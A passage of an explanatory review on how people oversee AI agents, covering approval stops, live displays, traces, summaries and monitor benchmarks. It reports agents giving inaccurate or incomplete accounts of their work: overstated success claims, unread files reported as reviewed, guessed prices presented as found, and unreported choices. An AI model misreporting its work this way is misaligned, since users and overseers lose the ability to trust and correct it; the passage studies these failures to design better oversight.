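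Reversibility is a good first test for whether to stop. If the user can restore an edited file from version control, a line in the record is usually enough. An agent should normally stop before sending a message, making a final payment or deleting something without a backup. These stops need not be frequent. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million actions taken through its developer service, and Claude estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. About half of the sample was software engineering, so the share is probably higher for agents that shop or send e-mail. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users more clearly whether they can undo an action. The agent should not be the only source of that information, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could restore a database.

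Cost also matters when a reversible action would be expensive to undo or when small actions add up. A limit on the running total would catch the 45 euros at the museum, but a limit on each purchase would not. In a long task, checking early that the agent has understood the request can save hours of rework, even if every step is reversible. The timing model suits this decision, but it includes only time. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

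An agent should also stop when the user knows something it doesn't. Only the user knows whether Sunday would do, or whether the colleague who owns a file has agreed to its deletion. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). An open question, or a choice between Sunday afternoon and Saturday morning, makes better use of what the user knows than an "Allow" button.

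It also follows that some requests should not go to the user. A person who can't read a shell command adds little by approving it. A designer could have a classifier review the command, or have the agent run it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect anything else. The agent would then ask the user only about consequences they can judge. The table applies these tests to some typical actions.

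| Action | Should the agent stop? | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Search the museum's calendar | No | A line in the record |
| Edit a file under version control | No, unless the change affects a stated restriction | The changed lines, available afterwards |
| Choose Sunday because Saturday is full | Yes, since only the user knows their plans | The original request and the available alternatives |
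| Run an unfamiliar command | Only if a sandbox or classifier can't settle it | What the command will change, in plain words |
| Pay for non-refundable tickets | Yes | Date, total, refund terms and the amount already spent |
| Send a file outside the company | Yes, unless the user has approved this file and recipient | The recipient, where the contents came from and any restriction |

Users' answers can also be ambiguous. Someone who has approved ten similar requests may want the agent to stop asking, or may just be tired. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, so an agent that needs broader permission should ask for it explicitly. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may want to keep that folder, or may object to freeing up space by deleting things at all. If the interface only lets the user say "no", without giving a reason,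 the agent may try to delete the next folder.

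## Can people follow an agent while it works?

An agent may take dozens of steps between approval requests. The user can follow those steps only if the interface shows them. When an agent books museum tickets, for example, a designer has to decide whether the user sees the calendar.

### What an interface can show

A computer-use agent can show its browser live, with a pointer that marks where it clicks. A coding agent can show changes to files as it makes them, with added and deleted lines in different colours. Either can stream its steps as text, one line per action, often with a reason. People who run several agents may also have a status display that shows which are working, waiting for an answer or finished.

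| Display | Awareness it mainly supports | What the user can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live browser view | Perception of the website's state (level 1) | Why the agent chose an option, and anything that passes too quickly |
| Streamed steps | Perception of the agent's actions (level 1), and comprehension if the stated reasons are accurate (level 2) | A mismatch between the description and the page |
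| File changes as they happen | Perception of the project's state (level 1), and comprehension for someone who reads code (level 2) | Effects on other parts of the program or outside it |
| Status display for several runs | Perception of each agent's state (level 1) | What the agents are doing, and whether it is right |

The levels in the table follow from Endsley's definitions. All four displays show the present or the recent past, so they do little to support projection (level 3) unless the designer adds something about the future, such as an outline around the button the agent is about to press.

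A live view is also more dependable than a stream of steps, because the date in the basket comes from the museum's own page. The agent may have written the text in a stream of steps, and that text can contradict the screen, as Zhou and colleagues observed. But a live view may show the basket for only two seconds, and a user who looks away then will miss it.

### What users want to see

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a taxonomy of the choices designers face. The researchers tried nine recent agents or watched demonstrations of them, then revised the taxonomy after interviewing eight practitioners. It has four categories: the user's request, the explanation of the agent's activities, the user's control, and the user's mental model of what the agent can do. Six of the 21 subcategories concern explanation.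 They cover where on the screen the agent acts, what it is doing, why, what it will do next, its overall plan, and whether it is running, waiting or finished. Cheng and colleagues did not rank the choices because they considered the field too young for firm advice.

They then ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the machine. Twenty employees of a large technology company typed requests to an "agent" while a researcher in another room moved the mouse. Participants looked for holiday homes or shopped for electronics. The researcher made deliberate mistakes, such as selecting the wrong dates or searching repeatedly for a colour the shop didn't offer. Other tasks led to a payment or a chat with customer service.

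Participants wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen at all times, with a pointer clearly different from their own. They also generally agreed that they would be unlikely to watch closely in real life, since that would defeat the purpose of delegating. A live view can still suit them if it needs only an occasional glance. One participant said that seeing the agent scroll would show whether it had gone through a whole list of rentals or looked at only six. A final message recommending the best rental might not mention how many the agent had checked.

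The amount of detail participants wanted depended on the task.

| Situation | What participants tended to want |
|---|---|
| A specific goal, low risk and confidence in the agent | To do something else and get a short report at the end |
| An exploratory goal, such as planning a trip to an unfamiliar country | Suggestions and options along the way |
| A choice that the request did not settle | The agent's reasoning at that point |
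| An unfamiliar website | Intermediate steps and pauses, even with little at stake |
| A payment, or contact with another person | Information in real time and a request for confirmation |

These preferences conflict when a routine task goes wrong, because a person who has left the screen won't see the agent make the wrong choice. Several participants recognised this, and one said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough if we assume that the user is not staring at this". Participants wanted the agent to notify them of problems, but it can only report problems it has detected, so if it selects the wrong dates without detecting the mistake, it will report success.

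The participants all worked for one company, already knew something about agents, and were thinking aloud, so they probably paid more attention than people at home would. Cheng and colleagues also report what participants said about the deliberate mistakes, but not how many noticed each one. The study is good evidence of what people want to see, but not of whether seeing it would keep them aware of what an agent is doing.

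### Following an agent step by step

An agent's work in a spreadsheet is difficult to check because a cell displays the result of a formula and hides the formula, so a wrong calculation can look like any other number. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight people used an early version of Pista, a spreadsheet agent, that paused after each step and highlighted every cell it had changed. Participants liked going step by step, but four said the highlighting didn't show how the agent had computed the values. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later ones. All eight wanted help deciding what to question.

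The finished version of Pista shows the formula behind a change, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of each cell. Sabouri and colleagues call this a "semantic diff", a display of changes in the units people think in. Pista pauses when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups smaller operations together. At each pause, the user can ask about the step or correct it without taking over the work. Users of Magentic-UI, a prototype by Mozannar and colleagues, can take over. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old one so the user can compare them.

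Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and a similar one with a plain version of the agent, which made all its changes at once and summarised them. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the details each explanation included, such as a step, a formula, a particular cell or the mechanism behind a change.

| Average per session | Pista | Plain version |
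|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The difference in explanations is statistically significant and is the study's closest measure of awareness. With Pista, people described more of the agent's procedure and formulas, while with the plain version they talked mainly about the agent's errors. However, the count measures how much people said, not whether it was correct. Pista had also just described each formula, so some participants may have been repeating what they had read.

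Some participants caught things during the work that they thought they would otherwise have missed. One noticed a decision about conditional formatting, a rule that colours cells according to their values. Five credited the list of proposed decisions that Pista shows before it starts, which is a plan preview and doesn't depend on watching the agent. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants detected errors that a review afterwards would not have revealed, but this rests largely on participants' own judgement. The averages imply about 34 issues with Pista and 28 with the plain version over all 16 sessions, a gap that two or three unusually careful people could account for. The counts also include issues that the software detected.

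Participants also trusted Pista more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues consider this trust well founded because people had seen how the agent reached its results. But participants met only about half the requirements with either version, so the work still needed careful checking. Clicking through every step may make people feel they have verified work they have only looked at.

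Participants were aged 21 to 31, and 12 of the 16 were graduate students. They worked on each task for about 15 minutes, with nothing else to attend to. Pista also waited for a click before each new step, so it couldn't get ahead of them.

### The attention problem

Most agents keep working whether or not anyone is watching. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the main difficulty as the short wait, from about 15 seconds to several minutes, while an agent works on a request. They interviewed 12 people, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched for mistakes, and one had stopped an agent after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the trace, the step-by-step record of the agent's work, impossible to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. One said, "I don't know what it's doing."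 Another regularly missed when the agent finished, despite watching for it.

Eleven of the 12 switched to other work during waits, and seven used their phones or social media. In a later experiment, people who had left an agent running said they had to keep checking whether it had finished, stalled or asked a question, so their attention was not completely free. Users may struggle to watch an agent for even one minute, compared with the half hour that Bainbridge's operators struggled to watch a quiet display, because watching isn't their job and they can easily switch to something else, such as e-mail.

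Pu and colleagues tried to give users a reason to stay while the agent works. Their tool, Sidecar, is a second chat next to the agent's own. A separate model reads the conversation, the trace and the work so far, then lists choices the agent has made that the user didn't specify. For a tool that organises a shared meal, it might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Sidecar also suggests ideas to explore. It can't change the agent's work, so users can ask it questions and think aloud without triggering any action.

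Sixteen people tried an agent with and without Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web tools, and they could do whatever they normally did while waiting. The median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it.

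| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling involved in the agent's work | 3.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Attention drifting from the task during waits | 6.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Understanding the agent's activity during waits | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |
| Noticing unrequested choices by the agent | 5.0 | 6.0 | No |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | Yes |

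The third and fourth rows come closest to measuring situation awareness. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, so it doesn't show that Sidecar failed to help. But the extra time people spent on the page doesn't prove that they understood more. Time is also an imperfect measure of attention, since one participant in the condition without Sidecar kept the agent on the screen while using their phone.

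The interviews were more encouraging. Six participants said they had noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised what kind of game the agent was building and redirected it. Without Sidecar, the same participant hadn't understood the agent's work until they saw the result. Picking out unrequested decisions appears to suit users better than showing the whole trace. However, many participants looked at Sidecar more than at the agent's code, so their understanding depended on which decisions a second model selected. Pu and colleagues don't report how often that model missed an important decision.

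Sidecar also doubled the median rating for mental demand. Some of the added effort may be useful, because passive processing is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. But some came from suggestions that were too frequent or about the wrong subject. A designer with no coding background got questions about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had found a font. People who delegate work to save effort may stop using a tool if they still have to spend much of that effort.

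A reliable estimate of the remaining time would let users leave without checking on the agent. Pu and colleagues tried to produce one with a language model, but its predictions weren't accurate enough and tended to overestimate the time. Until estimates improve, an agent that notifies the user when something needs attention will be more useful than a countdown.

### Several agents at once

One person cannot watch dozens of agents at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project on Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner, the engineer who started Bun, supervised about 50 agent workflows that moved its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used one of its models before release, so he is describing his own employer's product.

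According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the main phase among four groups of 16 agents. They rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, an average of roughly three lines a second. Nobody can read code that fast, let alone judge it. Sumner could still act on how the work was going overall. For example, he chose the four groups because an earlier arrangement was too slow. Each set of changes went through two reviews for faults before the agents saved it.

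When the agents finished rewriting, none of the code could be compiled into a program that could run. They then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors. One person can track the number of remaining errors without following the edits, and that number comes from the compiler rather than the agents' own reports. But it measures only whether the code compiles, and a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing.

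AgentGUI (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) is a dashboard for people who run many agents. It shows the agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. The user can open a desk to see an agent's actions, files and use of time, or send it a new instruction. In a test, eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about an agent's work with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 80%.

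These results provide little evidence about supervising several agents, because participants examined one recorded run at a time. The researchers also wrote the questions and gave hints about where to look. Someone supervising live agents has to work out which agent to look at and what to ask. The test was closer to reading a trace after the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found existing displays for that task wordy and prone to hide errors. Even at 90 seconds each, 15 questions about one run take more than 22 minutes.

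AgentGUI can also have a language model audit an agent's work and send it back if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 50 runs on each of four model sizes. One audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one of the smaller models, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. No users took part, and the scoring program checked only whether the agent had produced 15 requested files. An audit like this may improve the work without helping the user understand what the agent did.

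OrchVis is designed to direct the user's attention to the parts of the work that need it. In the system described by Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, a coordinating agent turns the user's request into goals, attaches conditions that software can check, and assigns the work to other agents. The user sees progress by goal and can open the individual steps. If a flight clashes with an evening show, OrchVis marks both goals, proposes repairs and pauses only the affected work. It also gives each goal a score:

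$$S = \frac{\text{hard constraints met}}{\text{all hard constraints}} + \lambda \times \frac{\text{soft constraints met}}{\text{all soft constraints}}$$

Hard constraints are requirements, soft constraints are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. The score could mislead a user who relied on it alone. Suppose λ is 0.5 and an agent finds museum tickets for the wrong day. They satisfy both of the user's preferences but only three of four requirements, so they score 0.75 + 0.5, or 1.25. Tickets that meet all four requirements but neither preference score only 1. OrchVis separately reports whether the goal has been achieved, and this yes or no would be better to display.

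Zhou built OrchVis but left user studies for future work, so nobody yet knows whether it helps people notice conflicts. Hiding the steps of successful goals can also hide unwanted actions. If an agent opens an unwanted account while buying the right tickets, it has still achieved its goal, and the user has no reason to look further.

### What kind of transparency helps?

Samir Passi, who with Dhanorkar interviewed developers about how they oversee agents, argues that the transparency current agents offer does not suit effective oversight. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that part of the problem is delegation. A user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal, and its work can drift away from what the user wanted. Agents also work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread. Passi and Singh, who draw on fieldwork in a computational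 biology laboratory, treat real-time monitoring as one of three oversight practices, alongside steering the agent and auditing its work afterwards, and argue that agents require more than a human in the loop.

In interviews by Pu and colleagues, people who could see an agent's steps often couldn't tell what it was doing, which supports Passi's criticism of raw traces. The criticism applies less well to Pista, whose users gave fuller explanations when the agent showed them formulas and waited. The content and pace of what an agent shows seem to matter more than the amount. But Pista's users didn't produce noticeably better spreadsheets, so this kind of transparency hasn't been shown to improve oversight. Their better understanding might help later, for instance if they had to change the spreadsheet themselves, but Sabouri and colleagues didn't test that.

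Suppose a user asks an agent to buy museum tickets and switches to another tab. When they return, a live display could start with the choices the agent made while they were away, such as "Saturday afternoon was full, so I chose Sunday", instead of its latest click. It would also need to list anything the agent had created or agreed to, such as an account in the user's name.

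## Does a summary afterwards show what the agent did?

People who leave an agent to work usually come back to a full trace and an action summary, which the agent normally writes. For a museum booking, the trace might contain fifty clicks and screenshots, and the summary two sentences. Reading the trace could take longer than buying the tickets by hand, but a user who reads only the summary won't see any mistakes the agent left out of it.

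### How much a summary leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final messages with their action logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. Sessions with any logged actions had about 65 on average, and the final message referred to about one in eleven. A language model given only the final message and asked to reconstruct the log recovered roughly a fifth of it, although it only had to name kinds of action, such as reading a file or running a command. A developer who knows the project might infer more.

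A summary should leave out most actions, since users don't need to know every file the agent opened, but agents may leave out the wrong ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' messages covered about the same share of the log whether or not the user later had to correct the work. The messages were not generally more similar to the agent's plan than to its actions, but they became more like the plan as the agent departed from it. A summary may therefore be least useful for spotting departures from the plan when they are largest.

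### Checking finished work against the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with 12 people each, on how people check an agent's work. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which lists every action in text, groups the actions under short summaries, saves screenshots and ends with a final answer.

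Participants first ran three tasks at once, the same tasks that Mozannar and colleagues describe. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results below reflect the work of the person and the agent together. The counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Task | Wrong results | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that was not in the cart |
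| Save a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll to the section with the recipes |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price that it could not find |

The single pizza error is the most instructive. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and according to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items. Because the log was wrong, the participant needed to look at the cart, and reading the log more carefully would not have helped.

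In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent estimated the child's price. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The estimate was easy to miss because it looked like any other price. Four participants checked the agent's work only when something in the result seemed unlikely, and four mostly reviewed the final result instead of the trace. Nine complained that the plans, reasoning text or screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful.

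### Three ways to shorten a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays. The Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes in order. The Citation design is a short paragraph that gives the answer, the justification and an outline of the process. The Specification design is a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. In all three, the user can click on a part to see the screenshots that support it, and the full trace stays available.

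Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, used each design to judge three finished tasks. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three. The researchers made the displays by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was mistaken. If the agent claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick.

| Design | Right verdict on a wrong answer | Right verdict on a correct answer | Average time |
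|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For wrong answers, these percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 right verdicts out of 23. The order is plausible, since a checklist directs attention to what the answer must satisfy. But each design was tested on different tasks, and the Flowchart may have had the hardest ones. People also spent the longest with the Specification and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation design. Some found it hard to fit the separate requirements back into the sequence of the agent's actions.

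Participants' rankings reflect the same difficulty. On average, they liked the original Magentic-UI display least, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking put it first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Participants identified wrong answers least often with the Flowchart, which emphasises process most.

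The museum purchase shows how this can happen. A summary might say that the agent opened the museum's website, checked the calendar, chose a date and added two tickets. A user would have taken the same steps, so nothing in the list looks wrong. But the agent chose the wrong date, and "chose a date" is true whether it picked Saturday or Sunday. A list of steps lets the user judge the method, but many errors occur in carrying it out. People judged plans in much the same way in He and colleagues' experiment.

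A process summary is more useful when the agent has skipped a step. In one task, the agent had to find places that particular reviewers recommended, and a participant noticed from the outline that the agent never checked whether the reviewer had a child.

Evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the display contained supporting evidence. One could see evidence for every criterion they could think of, which is a weaker test than whether the evidence supports the answer. People also tended to check things that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, though a correctly added total can still be wrong if one of the prices was a guess. In the last of the three studies, nine of the 12 participants made such easy checks, often while missing an error elsewhere.

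### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification with the full trace in one display, where clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the answer was unknown. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with a version of the original. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

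The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. For two separate groups, it is roughly:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4n - 9}\right) \times \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{SD}$$

The *M* terms are the averages, *SD* is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and *n* is the number of results in both groups. The bracket corrects for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate the difference. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the original display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation is about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The value is negative because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a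 medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when the person found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
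| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the person missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose with the new display only because nobody rejected two correct answers that people had rejected with the original. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display that the agent was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, since the display ticked a requirement whenever the trace contained a claim of success.

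A study with 12 people can show that a problem exists or detect a very large effect. If several experienced users overlook an invented price, designers have reason to address the problem, whatever its exact rate. But this study can't show that the new display has no effect on accuracy, because the interval for the effect includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to 83% would require about 265 independent judgements with each display. This study had 48, and they were not independent, because each person gave several.

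The results that look stronger also call for caution. The interval for the faster times includes zero, and the one for false confidence barely excludes it. Both results compare only some of the judgements, and the people who missed errors with one display may not have been the same people who missed them with the other. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several doubted they would put in that much effort in everyday life.

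### Assumptions and unsuccessful searches

Half of the participants who tried the three designs praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Each assumption marks a point where the agent could have done something else, which a list of completed actions doesn't show. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of residents' discounts. On a children's museum's site, which showed all the prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State. On the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user did not. The agent seems to have followed whichever path was easiest. A user who saw only the two totals would have no reason to suspect that they were based on opposite assumptions.

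Asking about each such choice would exhaust the user. Approval checkpoints can cover the important ones, and a summary can report those too small to justify an interruption. The summary has to be selective. It should include the assumption that the tickets are for two adults, which matters if one visitor is a student, but it can probably omit the choice of the English version of the website.

A summary should include unsuccessful searches because a user who reads "I found no child's price" should act differently from one who reads "the child's price is 20 dollars". If the agent estimates the missing price and reports only the total, the user can't tell that the price needs checking. One participant preferred the Specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs seemed to convey unjustified confidence. A summary should also separate missing information from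 contradictory information. The tickets may still be refundable if the agent found no refund policy, but not if the museum's terms rule out refunds.

Even a good list of failed searches doesn't show which useful sources the agent never opened. In the final study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and some wondered whether it had missed better sources. A list of the sites it used would help a user judge this, but only someone who knew something about the subject would know what was missing.

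### When the agent's account is wrong

The pizza log is one of many such cases. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The sessions come from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. The developers in it had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ in private companies.

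Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfulfilled. Another ran a code checker and reported "All clean", but it had kept only the line confirming that 236 files were checked, which didn't show whether the checker had found errors.

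Work the agent never did can be harder to notice. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviews of several files. The agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the unread files.

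Using another language model to check a summary doesn't always work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model classed 66 as supported, compared with 36 in the hand coding, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues got much better results with a detector built around the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. A designer who uses a model to check summaries therefore needs to test that particular checker.

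### Finding choices that nobody reported

An unreported choice is harder to catch than a false claim because it gives the user nothing to check. A summary can list such a choice only if somebody notices it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second language model, which they call a monitor, can find these choices. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 software examples each.

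| Part | How the researchers made it | What the monitor has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They deleted 484 rules from task documents but kept the code that follows them | Important behaviour that the document does not specify | How a test scores unanswered questions |
| SilentSwap | They made five changes to each program that its existing tests do not detect | Behaviour that contradicts the document | Accepting answers with a similar meaning instead of only exact matches |
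| FeedbackTrace | They took real sessions and cut them off just before the user objected | The decision that the user objected to | Deleting saved data during a clean-up |

FeedbackTrace comes closest to ordinary use, because real agents made the choices and real users objected to them. SpecGAP and SilentSwap use deliberately created gaps and contradictions, so the correct answers are clear, but the cases may be unusual.

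A monitor has to describe each choice and point to the evidence for it. Software checks the location of the evidence, and two other language models grade the description's meaning. All scores run from 0 to 1. In FeedbackTrace, a description gets 1 if it could replace the reference answer, 0.5 if it covers part of the same decision and 0 otherwise. In SilentSwap, a monitor gets 1 for explaining all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four and 0 for fewer.

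SpecGAP also penalises irrelevant findings. Suppose a monitor reports six findings, three of which fully match three of the five deleted rules. Its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/5. Its score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55, which is close to the best result any model achieved.

Sun and colleagues gave eight models either the original material or a version organised by their own method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. This method uses fixed rules, not a language model, to group each request in a recorded session with its actions and replies, and to link all of them to the original record.

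| Part | Average score with original material (range) | Average score with organised evidence (range) |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 (0.12–0.49) | 0.40 (0.22–0.56) |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 (0.13–0.69) | 0.44 (0.16–0.73) |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 (0.26–0.51) | 0.47 (0.28–0.52) |

Organising the evidence helped most models a little, but even the best ones missed much of what they were meant to find. When the researchers traced the failures of three models, they found that the evidence had usually been available, and in FeedbackTrace the relevant events were in the model's input every time. The models failed to identify which events mattered, much as people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies overlooked errors with the screenshots in front of them.

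Every FeedbackTrace example in the main test contains a decision worth reporting, so Sun and colleagues ran a smaller test in which half the examples did not. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the sessions that needed one and 84% of those that didn't, so its alarms are almost no help in telling the two apart. GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54% and 16%, respectively. If one session in ten contained a decision worth reporting, then in a hundred sessions GLM-5.3 would catch about five of the ten and raise about 14 false alarms. Nearly three in four of its alarms would be false, and users might soon stop reading them.

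The researchers also built their review method into Codex and ran five research tasks, each once with the review and once without. In one task, the agent had to check that a program could connect to an online service. All four checks passed, but only because the program reused a stored answer. Without the review, Codex reported that the connection worked, but with it, Codex wrote that the live connection remained unverified. In another task, the agent had to choose between two measures of success that the user had not ranked. Without the review, it chose one and explained its assumption in the final message, but with the review, it asked the user first. Asking first is better than any summary when the choice affects everything that follows. These five pairs of runs illustrate the idea, but they used selected problems and can't show how often the method works.

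Sun and colleagues did not test any of this with users. The scores measure whether a monitor can find and describe a choice, but a person who receives the description may still ignore it, misunderstand it or trust it too much.

### A summary that separates facts from claims

Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success name what it applies to, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. The same idea works for the museum purchase. Suppose the agent ends with this message:

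> All done! I booked two museum tickets for this weekend at the best available price. You'll get a confirmation by e-mail shortly.

A user who wanted Saturday could read this and close the window. An interface could instead present the same purchase as follows:

| Part of the summary | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded effects** | Two tickets for Sunday 15 November at 14:00. You asked for Saturday afternoon. | Museum's confirmation page, compared with the request |
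| | 36 euros charged: 24 for the tickets and 12 for a special exhibition | Museum's receipt |
| | Account opened with the museum in your name | Museum's registration page |
| **Assumptions** | Sunday is acceptable because Saturday afternoon was full | Agent's choice, not confirmed by you |
| | You want the special exhibition, and neither visitor qualifies for a discount | Agent's choice, not confirmed by you |
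| **Unverified claims** | "Best available price": the agent opened no other seller's website | Log of visited pages |
| | Refunds: the agent looked for the terms on two pages and did not find them | Log of visited pages |
| | Confirmation e-mail: the agent has not checked your inbox | Log of actions |

The software around the agent should fill in the recorded effects from the museum's pages and its own log, so that the agent can't leave out the account or describe Sunday as "this weekend". The agent can propose the assumptions, and a monitor can look for others. Any claim in the agent's message that has no matching record goes under unverified claims, so the software doesn't have to decide whether it is false. The interface shouldn't put a green tick next to anything that only the agent has vouched for.

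The new version is several times longer than the original message, which is reasonable for a purchase but not for every small edit to a file. For routine work, an interface could show only the effects that differ from the request or that the user can't undo, and keep the rest one click away. It should still show the number of hidden assumptions, because two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study thought a short list meant something was missing.

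Nobody has tested this layout, and the closest evidence gives little reason to expect people to catch many more errors with it. It should make some errors easier to see, since the wrong day is now in the first line. It would not reveal errors that leave no trace in the records, such as code defects that cause no failed test or warning. A fair test would therefore include summaries with a fact missing or in the wrong group, and would measure whether people became too confident in them.

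Any summary is also limited because it comes after the agent has acted. Users of Pista, the spreadsheet agent, thought that taking part in the work had helped them find errors they would have missed in a later review. The museum's customer can now see at a glance that the tickets are for Sunday, but has already paid for them and doesn't know whether the museum will give a refund.

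## Do people in practice know what their agents did?

Someone who has an agent buy museum tickets may get the right ones without knowing that the agent also opened an account. Few researchers have directly tested whether people know what their agents did. Most have measured something easier, such as how confident people feel or whether they catch a planted mistake.

### Measuring awareness

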